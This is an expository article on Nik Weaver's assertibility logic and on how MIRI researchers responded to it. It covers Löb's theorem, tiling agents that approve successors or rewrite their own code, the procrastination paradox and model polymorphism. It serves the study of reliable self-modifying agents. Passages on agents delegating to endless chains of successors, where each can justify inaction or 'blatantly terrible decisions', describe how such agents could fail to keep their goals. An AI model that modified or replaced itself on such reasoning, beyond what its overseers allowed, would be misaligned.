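# How MIRI researchers received Nik Weaver's proposal for self-trusting agents

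## The problem MIRI posed and Weaver's answer in 2013

An agent that reasons by formal proof starts from fixed axioms, derives new sentences by fixed rules, and acts once it has derived a sentence that permits the action. Working software agents are not much like this, but proof-based agents are precise enough to prove theorems about. One such theorem shows that, in general, a proof-based agent cannot rely on the conclusions of another agent that reasons exactly as it does. In December 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a way around much of this difficulty, in which an agent may act on a conclusion that it knows to be provable, even though it has not proved the conclusion itself.

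The question came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI aligned with human interests. Weaver, a professor of mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis, works on functional analysis, quantization and the foundations of mathematics. He had been writing about truth and circularity since *Constructive truth and circularity* (2009). In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview MIRI published in 2014, he recalled that when he read MIRI's work, he immediately thought his own ideas should be relevant.

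### Löb's theorem and the spaceship

The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers. Let S be PA or any stronger system whose axioms a computer can list, and write Prov(A) for the claim that S contains a proof of the sentence A. Numbers can encode proofs, so Prov(A) is itself a statement of arithmetic, and S can reason about it. Anyone who trusts S will accept the *soundness scheme*:

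Prov(A) → A, for every sentence A.

The soundness scheme for S, Prov(A) → A, means that if A is provable in S, then A is true. By *Löb's theorem*, a consistent S can prove Prov(A) → A only when it can already prove A. So S cannot prove the scheme for statements it cannot already prove, which is exactly where an agent would use it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" expresses the consistency of S, and a consistent S cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the soundness scheme for S as new axioms does not help, because an agent that reasons in the resulting stronger system needs the scheme for *that* system, which Löb's theorem again rules out.

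In the interview, Weaver imagines that he wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that it will not blow up. He has an idea for a proof, but the details are extremely tedious, so he writes a program to fill them in and check them. If the program reports success and he has proved that it works correctly, he knows that there is a proof that the ship will not blow up. But if he reasons strictly within S, he still does not know that the ship will not blow up, because inferring this from the existence of a proof uses an instance of the soundness scheme. He can only go through the proof line by line, already knowing that every line will check out.

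### Agents that build agents

Logicians had known about this limit for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed it as a problem for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which MIRI released in October 2013. Their agent has a goal, G, and takes an action only after proving that the action serves G. Its possible actions include building another agent and rewriting its own code.

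If the agent wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule, it can inspect the successor's design and prove that the successor will never act without a proof that the act serves G. But the parent needs to know that the successor's acts do serve G, and to get there from the existence of proofs it needs the soundness scheme for the successor's system. If that system is S, the parent can't prove the scheme. If it is suitably weaker than S, the parent may be able to prove it sound, just as PA plus the assumption "PA is sound" can prove the soundness of plain PA. So the parent can approve only successors with weaker systems, and the same limit applies to each successor in turn. The chain ends after finitely many generations, however strong the first system is, and agents that were supposed to improve themselves lose mathematical ability at every step.

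This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted *tiling* agents, which approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves, generation after generation. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport still name Löb's theorem as the source of the serious obstacles to tiling for agents that must prove their actions good.

MIRI treated the problem as part of *Vingean reflection*, which means reasoning about a smarter agent in general terms, without working out in advance what it will do. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every scenario, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says in its abstract that real machines are unlikely to run on formal proof, but defends proof-based agents as the best formal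 model of abstract reasoning then available.

### Four cases of blocked trust

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, began with a simpler case than that of successors. He imagined a machine M that reasons within S and is permitted to perform some action once it has proved some sentence A. He then described four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M should be able to act but cannot.

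In the naturalistic trust problem, M builds an assistant that reasons within S and sends an alert when it has proved A. M learns from the alert that A is provable, but that is not the licensing sentence. The same difficulty arises in the spaceship example.

The problem of reflective trust involves no assistant. M finds a short proof that A is provable, and perhaps an algorithm that would write out the proof of A, but that proof is astronomically long. M knows that A is provable but cannot act on that knowledge.

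For *reflectively coherent trust*, the licensing sentence is now general: "for every n, A(n)". M has proved that for every n, S proves A(n), but it cannot infer "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some choice of S would allow this step, and Weaver answered that no consistent S containing PA does. Let A(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof in S of 0 = 1". The following argument can be carried out in S. Take any n. If n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check shows this, and S proves A(n). If n does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves that every instance is provable. If S could then infer the general sentence, it would prove its own consistency.

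*Disjunctive trust.* M has proved "A, or A is provable", without knowing which. Weaver credits this formulation to Cameron Freer. In the interview he dresses it up with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was open in 2014. Imagine a proof that if the hypothesis is true the ship will not blow up, and a second proof that if it is false, then there exists a proof that the ship will not blow up. Either way the ship is safe, and either way M stays on the ground. (The hypothesis is no longer open. As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a computer-checkable proof on 20 November 2026, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Any sentence that M has not settled would do as well in the example.)

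An obvious patch is to leave M's beliefs alone and change what it may act on. Whenever A licenses an action, "A is provable" also licenses it, as does "it is provable that A is provable", and so on. This *iterated-provability rule* solves the problems of naturalistic and reflective trust at once. M still cannot deduce A from the assistant's alert, so the rule does not conflict with Löb's theorem, but M can now act on the alert without deducing A.

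The rule does not help with the general sentence, because M has "for every n, A(n) is provable" and the rule requires "the sentence 'for every n, A(n)' is provable". In Weaver's consistency example, S proves the first statement about its own consistency, but a sound S never proves the second. The missing proof may not exist at all, whereas the trouble with reflective trust was long computations. In the disjunctive case, M has "A, or A is provable". To reduce this to "A is provable", M would need the law "if A, then A is provable". That law is not available, because Gödel showed that some true sentences have no proof in S.

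Weaver considered and dropped two other repairs. The first was to let M use a truth predicate to argue that A is true on either branch. But a truth predicate that applies to sentences containing itself leads to the liar paradox, and one restricted to the old language does not cover the proofs that M can now write with the new predicate. The second was to let M delete every "it is provable that" from a sentence before deciding whether the sentence is a licence. But PA proves that if its own consistency is provable in PA, then 0 = 1 is provable in PA. Deleting the provability predicates from this theorem leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

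### Assertibility

What Weaver put in place of provability was *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics the justification is a proof, in the sense of an argument that really does compel assent, as opposed to a string of symbols that obeys the rules of some particular system. He wrote □A, "box A", for "A is assertible". One might object that this is too vague for exact work. Weaver's reply was to give axioms for it:

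- □(A and B) is equivalent to □A and □B.
- □(A or B) is equivalent to □A or □B.
- □(for every n, A(n)) is equivalent to: for every n, □A(n).
- If □A(n) for some n, then □(for some n, A(n)).
- If □(A → B), then □A → □B.
- A → □A. This is the law he calls *capture*.

The sentence inside a box may itself contain boxes.

Formal provability fails several of these tests. S proves "A or not A" for an undecidable A without proving either half, and the law for "every" fails in the consistency example. Weaver defends the law for "every" by arguing that if each instance has a warrant, the warrants together justify the general claim. This is a broad idea of justification, since one warrant may combine infinitely many others and so need not be something a finite machine could write down. He defends capture by stipulating that a proof must be recognisable as a proof, so any proof of A converts trivially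 into a proof that A is provable.

Weaver does not accept as an axiom the converse of capture, □A → A, which is called *release*. He objects that accepting release means vouching for every proof, including proofs that use release, even though a perfect justification for A would seem to guarantee that A is true. Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, compares release to an axiom system that affirms its own consistency. He also gives up the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for sentences about assertibility, because putative proofs may refer to one another in a circle and leave no fact of the matter about which are valid. The resulting logic is *intuitionistic*. For ordinary arithmetical sentences he keeps excluded middle by adding its instances as axioms, so the split on the Riemann hypothesis is still legitimate.

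A liar sentence shows why release and excluded middle both have to be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, since that is what L means, but by capture L is assertible. This contradiction proves not-L. Release gives "if L is assertible, then L", which together with not-L implies that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so we have a contradiction. If we add excluded middle instead, L is either assertible or not. If it is, then L and not-L are both assertible, and hence so is 0 = 1. If it is not, then L holds, which we have refuted. Either way, 0 = 1 is assertible. Without either principle the argument does not go through, a point Weaver had already relied on in *Intuitionism and the liar paradox* (2010).

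The argument stops just short of a contradiction, since the axioms still yield that 0 = 1 is *not not* assertible. The two negations would cancel in classical logic, but they do not in intuitionistic logic. Weaver reads the result as an admission that we cannot rule out the possibility of a compelling proof of a falsehood, and he treats this as the reason for refusing release. In *Truth and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) says that such a proof would be outrageous, but that "outrageous" does not entail "false". This may disappoint readers who wanted an agent that is certain of its own good sense.

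### The two theorems

To turn the axioms into something an agent can use, Weaver starts from a system S in the language of arithmetic that extends PA. He adds the box symbol, the box axioms, and logic and induction for the enlarged language. These, with the axioms of S, are the main axioms. He then adds the *jump axiom*, which states that every main axiom is assertible. The resulting system is S□.

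Theorem 3.1 states that S□ proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of S□ is assertible. For any sentence A, then, S□ proves Prov(A) → □A, where Prov now means provability in S□. S□ proves the theorem's general sentence by induction on the lines of a proof. The main axioms are assertible by the jump axiom. The jump axiom does not cover itself, but it is an axiom, so capture makes it assertible too. Every other line follows from earlier lines by modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B), and the box axioms imply that it is assertible if those earlier lines are. The theorem also states that the consistency of S□ is assertible. By the argument from the consistency example, S□ proves that, for every n, the sentence "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" is provable. Each of these sentences is therefore assertible, and by the law for "every", so is the general sentence that no n encodes such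 a proof.

Theorem 3.2 addresses the suspicion that a system that vouches for itself will vouch for anything. It shows that if S is sound, meaning that its axioms are true of the natural numbers, and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A under any fixed number of boxes. The boxed cases matter because Weaver's agents act on boxed sentences. Anything follows from 0 = 1, so an agent that proved □(0 = 1) could prove □A for every sentence A, and would then be permitted to take every action on its list.

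Weaver's proof builds up a collection of sentences that count as false, in stages. Stage 0 contains every false sentence of arithmetic and no sentence of the form □A. At each later stage, □A is added if A was in the collection at the stage before, and compound sentences are added according to their parts. A conditional A → B is added once there is a stage at which B is in the collection and A is not. Weaver then checks that no axiom of S□ is ever added and that modus ponens never leads from sentences outside the collection to one inside it, so no theorem of S□ is in the collection. If A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then A is in the collection from stage 0, □A from stage 1, □□A from stage 2, and so on, so none of these sentences is a theorem.

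S must be sound, and consistency is not enough. Suppose S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then S is also consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, yet S proves that 0 = 1 is provable. Theorem 3.1 then gives □(0 = 1). The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on whether the person who chose S chose a sound system, which the agent cannot establish by its own reasoning.

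### The box rule

Finally, Weaver connects assertibility to action with his *box rule*, under which □A licenses any action that a sentence A licenses.

Naturalistic and reflective trust now follow immediately, because if A is known to be provable, Theorem 3.1 gives □A. In the reflectively coherent case, "for every n, A(n) is provable" gives "for every n, □A(n)", and the law for "every" turns this into □(for every n, A(n)), which is a licence. The disjunctive case takes a few more lines. Let A be "the ship will not blow up".

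1. The agent has proved: A, or A is provable.
2. By Theorem 3.1, if A is provable then □A. So: A, or □A.
3. By capture, if A then □A. So: □A, or □A.
4. That is just □A.
5. A licenses building the ship, so by the box rule □A licenses it as well.

The iterated-provability rule broke down at line 3 because "if A, then A is provable" is not a law, although "if A, then A is assertible" is.

Weaver's proposal does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent never infers A. It derives □A and starts building, even though it might have no proof that the ship will not blow up. Weaver lowered the standard for action from A to □A, which is slightly weaker and which the agent can reach.

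Weaver also checked that he had not lowered the standard too far. The idea of deleting provability predicates had failed because of the sentence "if PA's consistency is provable in PA, then so is 0 = 1", but that sentence causes no problem here. Theorem 3.1 allows the agent to infer assertibility from provability, but not provability from assertibility. A box around an implication can be split into boxes around its two halves, but no rule allows the reverse, so the agent never derives a boxed version of "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

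Weaver's earlier systems had also included a weaker form of release, a rule of deduction that allowed A to be inferred once □A had been proved. He left it out in 2013 because it would complicate the statement of Theorem 3.1. A proof that used the rule k times would show only that its conclusion is assertible under k + 1 boxes. An agent that follows the box rule loses little from the omission, since it may act on □A anyway.

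All of this concerns a machine that needs permission for one particular action, and any helper it uses only proves theorems. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed a broader problem, in which a parent agent must give general approval, in advance, to whatever its successor may decide to do. Weaver called that problem much harder and offered a separate construction for it, a chain of successor agents that relies on what he described as nonstandard reasoning.

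## The first reactions at MIRI, December 2013 to February 2014

MIRI held its sixth workshop on logic, probability and reflection in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists thirteen participants, including Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Baez and Cameron Freer. Weaver is not on the list, but he came on the first day and gave a tutorial on his paper, according to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). In the 20 December version of the paper, Weaver thanks the participants for a stimulating discussion.

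The participants wrote up their own results in seven short notes. Benja Fallenstein, a participant from the University of Bristol, introduced the notes in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* as quick and somewhat dirty. None of their titles refers to assertibility. MIRI pointed its readers to *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), a forum post Fallenstein had written on the day the workshop opened, for comment on Weaver's idea.

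The post discusses only the iterated-provability rule, which lets an agent act on a proof of A, a proof that A is provable, and so on. Fallenstein notes that Weaver did not consider this rule entirely sufficient and that his paper was mostly about a much more involved proposal. Deciding whether the post's objection also applies to assertibility therefore takes a separate argument.

### A theorem prover with a hidden count

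Fallenstein's example is an AI that reasons in PA and takes an action X only after proving that X is safe. The AI comes across an automated theorem prover that also reasons in PA and displays a lemma, A. The AI can prove that if A holds, X is safe.

Since the AI has a proof of "if A, then X is safe", it can also prove that this implication is provable. It has checked that the prover works correctly, so it can prove that A is provable. Together these give "it is provable that X is safe", and the iterated-provability rule lets the AI act. If the prover had established only that A is provable, the AI would get "it is provable that it is provable that X is safe", and the rule would still let it act.

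Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same sceptical reaction to this. Suppose the prover also follows the iterated-provability rule. It displays A once it has a proof of A, or a proof that A is provable, or a proof that this is provable, and so on, but the display shows only A. The AI can then prove only that, for some number n, the sentence formed by putting "it is provable that" in front of A n times is true. The rule lets the AI act if it can prove this for a specific n, but not if n is unknown. If the display showed n next to A, the AI could act. Without n, it cannot use the prover's work, even though both accept sentences under the same rule.

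### The thesis advisers

Fallenstein then partly defended the rule with a parable. A young mathematician relies on a surprising theorem. When asked for the proof, she replies that she heard the theorem from her thesis adviser, who reasons in the same system and states only what he has checked. The adviser heard it from his own adviser, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has verified that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

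This cannot happen in a sound formal system. Fallenstein considers a system, PA*, which is PA plus the scheme "if PA* proves A, then A", asserting its own soundness. Advisers who reasoned in PA* could accept the theorem as they do in the parable, but PA* is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein's intuition is that any satisfactory way around the Löbian obstacle must make some quantity decrease with each step back along the chain, so that after finitely many steps one reaches someone who did the proof. If each adviser has to use a weaker system than her student, that quantity is the strength of the system, and MIRI wanted to avoid losing strength in this way.

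Under the iterated-provability rule, the layer count falls instead. If a prover gets A from another prover's display, where A appears with the number 1584, it can display A only with a number of at least 1585. Tracing the chain back from 1585 therefore leads, within 1585 steps, to the prover that originally proved A. Every prover in the chain reasons in PA, so the chain loses no mathematical strength. On this view, the AI is right to ignore a display without a number, because the chain behind it might be endless.

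Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to answer that endless chains occur only in infinite worlds, which have many other problems, such as utilities that do not converge. Fallenstein agreed that our world is probably finite. But PA and the usual axioms of set theory can describe infinite worlds, and if a solution failed in one of them, someone could turn that failure into a formal proof of a contradiction, as with PA*. This argument works best against agents that add a trust axiom. An agent that only changes what it may act on adds no axioms, so its mistakes would lead to bad actions but not necessarily to a contradiction.

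Some readers of the post doubted that this mattered for real systems. One commenter wrote that a real theorem prover always has some small chance of error, which would ruin both the Löbian argument and the proposed solution. Fallenstein agreed that a real agent would have to reason probabilistically, but replied that nobody yet really understood how to do this for logical statements. The problems might disappear in that setting, though Fallenstein saw no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. Fallenstein added that an AI would probably still use deductive logic on another AI's source code, even if it needed probabilities to connect the result to an imperfect physical processor.

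Another comment proposed attaching a probability to every imported statement. Confidence would then fall along a chain of trust, much as Fallenstein's layer count does, until someone needed the statement badly enough to ask for the proof. This would deal with the thesis advisers, but it does not settle how far an agent should trust a flawless copy of its own reasoning, which is the case that Löb's theorem is about. On that question, one commenter said that an ideal reasoner should doubt its own conclusions exactly as much as it doubts those of an equally good reasoner elsewhere.

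### Does assertibility escape the objection?

Weaver's full proposal replaces the layers of provability with boxes. The following analysis applies his axioms and his proof of Theorem 3.2 to Fallenstein's example, to examine how the boxes handle a hidden count. Neither Weaver nor MIRI's researchers made this analysis.

Suppose the AI and the prover both reason in S□ and follow the box rule. The prover displays A once it has proved A under any number of boxes (A, □A, □□A and so on), but it does not show the number. The AI then knows that for some n, the sentence "A under n boxes" is provable. By Theorem 3.1, whatever is provable is assertible, which adds a box. So the AI has "A under some number of boxes", without knowing the number, and this does not satisfy the box rule.

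Capture lets the AI add boxes, which is enough if it knows an upper bound on n. For example, if n is at most 100, the AI can add boxes until every case has 101, and then act. The iterated-provability rule works the same way when the bound is known, because PA proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. Without a known bound, the AI would need release to remove boxes, and Weaver does not accept release.

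Weaver's proof of Theorem 3.2 shows that a cleverer derivation would not help. The proof builds a collection of false sentences in stages, and if S is sound, no theorem of S□ ever enters it. Let A be a false sentence of arithmetic. "A under k boxes" enters at stage k, but "A under some number of boxes" never enters, because at every stage there are larger numbers of boxes that the collection has not yet reached. By Weaver's clause for conditionals, the collection at stage k therefore also contains "if A under some number of boxes, then A under k boxes". So S□ does not prove that conditional for any k, and an AI that does not know whether A is false has no general way to get from "A under some number of boxes" to a licence.

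An agent that counted the unnumbered sentence as a licence would have no guarantee against acting on a falsehood. Theorem 3.2 guarantees only that S□ never proves a false A under any *fixed* number of boxes. The unnumbered sentence never enters the collection, so the proof does not rule out S□ proving that sentence for some false A.

The simpler rule does better here. If PA proves that A is behind some number of layers of provability, then, because PA is sound, such a number exists and the layers can be removed one by one until only A is left. So A is true, and the extra inference is safe. But a similar problem arises if the prover also uses the extended rule. The AI then learns that "A is behind some number of layers" is provable. To act, it needs that sentence itself, and by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer a sentence from its provability.

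How much this matters depends on where the prover comes from. An agent that builds its own assistant can have it display the boxes along with the sentence, with almost no extra work, but a prover that the agent finds in its environment, as in Fallenstein's example, may not display them.

### Nine boxes, then eight

Weaver himself used the number of boxes when he turned to the harder problem of an agent letting a successor decide what to do. He suggested that one way to avoid this problem is to let the successor think but not act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant again. For an agent that rewrites its own code, this could mean putting some parts of the code off limits.

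When the successor has to act, the idea is easiest to see in the finite example Weaver gave in his interview with MIRI. Let B be "the ship will not blow up". An agent that is willing to build the ship once it has proved B under nine boxes should also be willing to build a successor that requires a proof of B under eight. If the successor proves B under eight boxes, that sentence is provable and hence assertible, which adds the ninth box. The successor can build a third agent that requires seven, and so on. All these agents reason in the same system, but the chain ends with an agent that requires a proof of B itself.

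To get an endless chain, Weaver replaced the nine with a constant that has no definite value. He added infinitely many new constants to the system, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i, so that each constant is one greater than the next. The first agent, M₁, acts only if it can prove that its action leads to "G under κ₁ boxes", where G says that the goal is achieved. Its successor, M₂, follows the same rule with κ₂. M₁ can then approve switching on M₂:

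1. M₁ can prove that if it switches on M₂, then M₂ will take some action.
2. M₁ can prove that M₂ takes an action only when the system proves "if M₂ takes this action, then G under κ₂ boxes".
3. By Theorem 3.1, that conditional is assertible.
4. M₂ does take the action, so by capture "M₂ takes this action" is assertible. By the box axiom for conditionals, "G under κ₂ boxes" is assertible too.
5. This is G under κ₂ + 1 boxes. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, M₁ has its licence.

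Line 1 is a real assumption, because M₂ might search forever and do nothing. Weaver suggested that the assumption could hold trivially if a brute-force method is known to work and M₂ only has to look for a more efficient one. One could also define the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing counts as acceptable.

M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and the chain can continue indefinitely. Weaver regards the agents' standards as effectively equivalent, even though later agents seem to face stricter ones, because the constants have no definite values. Replacing κ with κ + 1 turns each agent into its predecessor without changing what it can prove.

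Weaver called this reasoning nonstandard. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy the κ axioms, because a sequence of whole numbers that drops by one at each step has to end. The axioms are still consistent if the original system is, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and a large enough starting number satisfies any finite selection. Weaver's intuition was that κ₁ is some unspecified very large number.

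The enlarged system's weak point is safety. Weaver assumed that versions of Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 hold for it, but his proof of Theorem 3.2 relies on axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers, and the κ axioms are not. The proof also covers only fixed numbers of boxes, and κ₁ is not a fixed number, so the gap is the same as with the hidden count. Weaver also pointed out that the κ licences do not respect the box rule. He thought transfinite degrees of assertibility could repair this but did not pursue the idea.

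### The procrastination paradox

In an endless chain of agents, every agent might leave the work to the next one. Yudkowsky wrote about this at the workshop, in a note called "The Procrastination Paradox". For example, there could be one agent for each day, forever, with the shared goal that somebody presses a button on some day. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will, and each agent's formal system proves that the next agent's system is sound.

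Today's agent can reason as follows. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone. If it leaves the button alone, it has a proof that a later agent will press it, and because its system is sound, a later agent will. Either way, somebody presses the button after today, so today's agent leaves it alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will.

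In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) encountered a version of this problem when they gave agents an axiom for trusting future versions of themselves that use the same proof system. They found that this axiom, though it seems reasonable, could justify "blatantly terrible decisions". When they based their agents on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof they were attempting failed.

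Weaver's κ chain seems open to the same failure. M₁ needs to know only that M₂ will take some action, and switching on M₃ is an action. If every agent does nothing except switch on the next, each is licensed to act but none achieves the goal. This causes no contradiction, because no agent can remove the boxes and conclude that the goal is achieved. The number of boxes does fall at each step, as Fallenstein wanted, but it starts at κ₁ and never reaches zero. By contrast, in the chain that starts with nine boxes, an agent eventually has to prove B itself.

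At the workshop, Christiano and Fallenstein found a chain that needs no unsound theories, although it works only for some goals. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, starts from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence of consistent but unsound theories, each of which proves the next one sound. In the replacement sequence, Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound, and each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent because a mechanical check shows that n encodes no such proof.

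Consistency is a weaker guarantee than soundness, but it is enough for a goal like "the world is never destroyed", as long as a computation can settle whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. If Tₙ₊₁ proved this claim and it was false, the world would be destroyed by some particular time, PA could prove this by calculation, and Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent that uses Tₙ can trust a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁ with this goal. The argument does not work for "somebody presses the button on some day", because no single day without a press would refute that claim.

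### Weaver's view in February 2014

Weaver had written in his paper that a nonstandard solution was probably unavoidable unless the problem changed in some fundamental way. In an interview MIRI published in February 2014, he said that a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had since made this idea precise. He used procrastination to explain the theorem's point, saying it was not clear that he should be allowed to build a duplicate of himself and delegate his goals to it, because the duplicate might do the same, and so on without end.

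The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked how research so distant from working software might be useful. Weaver agreed that it was very theoretical and compared it to pure mathematics, where some work becomes very important, most does not, and it is hard to predict which will.

Muehlhauser also asked which directions looked promising. Weaver did not recommend assertibility. On the Löbian obstacle, he felt that "something essential is missing from our current problem description" and wanted researchers to look for ways to modify it. Among existing approaches, he preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, in which agents reason with an unspecified number as a parameter and each step of trust in a successor lowers that number by one.

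## MIRI's 2015 report and summer workshop

In January 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the field in *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, which MIRI released as the fourth of six reports on its research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), lists four topics under "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows) and Vingean reflection.

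The report starts from the economists' model of a rational agent, which chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Such an agent plans a series of decisions by backward induction, working out the best choice in every situation it might face at the last step, then at the step before that, and so on back to the present. A self-improving agent that planned this way would have to be as intelligent at the outset as its later versions. Fallenstein and Soares object that the model therefore assumes away the problem they want to understand, which is how an agent can reason about later versions more intelligent than itself. They do not object to the model because of the computing it would require.

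The report gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because that would have required them to play world-class chess themselves, but they knew from the code that it was trying to win. An agent needs the same kind of abstract knowledge about its successors, which the report models with formal proof. People use formal logic when they need very high confidence in a program, so the authors expected that smarter machines might do the same.

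Fallenstein and Soares had described a standard design for such agents in their 2014 conference paper. The agent has a fallback, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The suggester may be very clever, but nobody has to trust it, because the agent checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise uses the fallback. Anyone who believes what the proof system proves can see that this agent never does worse than its fallback.

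If an agent considers installing a new version of itself with the same design, and both versions use ZFC, the agent meets the Löbian obstacle and does not rewrite itself. Fallenstein and Soares noticed an upside in the button example, where the agent presses the button now because it cannot trust its later self. They therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

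### Two waterfalls

Herreshoff's *waterfall* is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. An agent that uses one theory can therefore approve a successor that uses the next. One version uses the device from Fallenstein's 2013 sequence. Let Tₙ be PA plus axioms stating that Tₙ₊₁ is sound unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC.

If ZFC is consistent, so are these theories. By Gödel's second theorem, adding the false statement "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves that some number m is the first to encode a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axioms of Tₘ then have no content, so Tₘ amounts to PA, which is sound. Tₘ₋₁ adds only the true claim that Tₘ is sound, so it is sound too, and the same argument applies to each earlier theory back to T₀. The enlarged theory thus proves that each Tₙ is consistent. If some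 Tₙ were in fact inconsistent, the enlarged theory would also prove that, by direct calculation, and would contradict itself, but we know it is consistent.

But the theories are not sound. Let G be the sentence "some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC".

1. Suppose PA can prove that every theory in the sequence proves G. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it knows that Tₙ₊₁ proves G.
2. Tₙ can then reason that either n itself encodes a contradiction, in which case G is true, or Tₙ₊₁ is sound, in which case G is true again. So Tₙ proves G.
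3. PA can follow this argument. It therefore proves that *if* "every theory in the sequence proves G" is provable, then every theory in the sequence proves G.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the second half outright.

So every theory in the waterfall proves that ZFC is inconsistent. This is an arithmetic version of the procrastination paradox, because each theory relies on the next one for the contradiction.

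The *consistency waterfall* is Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence of theories from the December 2013 workshop. It blocks step 2, because each theory proves only that the next is consistent, and a consistent theory may still prove a false G. But an agent can then trust its successors only about claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false.

Fallenstein and Soares put expected utility into this form by giving each future timestep a weight, with the weights adding up to a finite total. The claim that an action does at least as well as the fallback compares two infinite sums. It is equivalent to the claim that, for every pair of cut-off times s and t, the action's weighted payoff up to s, plus all the weight that remains after s, is at least the fallback's weighted payoff up to t. If the action does worse than the fallback, this inequality fails for some pair of cut-offs.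 The agent can therefore approve an endless sequence of rewrites, provided that the payoffs, the weights and their total are rational numbers it can compute.

### Model polymorphism

An agent in a waterfall has to change its theory every time it rewrites itself. *Model polymorphism* lets an agent require the same thing of every successor. It is the later name for the parametric polymorphism that Weaver had liked in 2014. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an implementation of model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL).

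They first obtained a version of the soundness scheme by assuming that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. This is an infinite size so large that a collection of that size can serve as a universe of sets. They built a model of HOL inside this universe. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and a second set of theorems shows that the relevant sentences mean the same thing outside it. So if HOL proves A, A is true. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the proof of A cannot assume that the cardinal exists. More generally, assuming n + 1 nested cardinals of this kind makes it possible to show in HOL that proofs assuming n of them are sound.

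So far, this is the old descending chain. Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number with a variable. Fallenstein and Kumar imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Let C(t) mean that there are t nested cardinals of the right kind, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof of this sentence:

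for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

The designers want to prove the same sentence about the original system.

1. For t = 0, they check the original system's own behaviour, leaving its replacement mechanism aside.
2. For t + 1, suppose C(t + 1) holds and the system installs v. It has a proof that C(t) implies Safe(t, v). Since t + 1 cardinals are enough to trust a proof that assumes t of them, v is safe for t updates.
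3. Installing v was itself an update, so the original system is safe for t + 1 updates.

This proves the sentence about the original system, and v may require the same sentence of its own successors. Each act of trust uses up one cardinal, but each update also reduces by one the number of updates left to justify. The proof uses a slightly different model of HOL for each t, which is roughly the source of the name.

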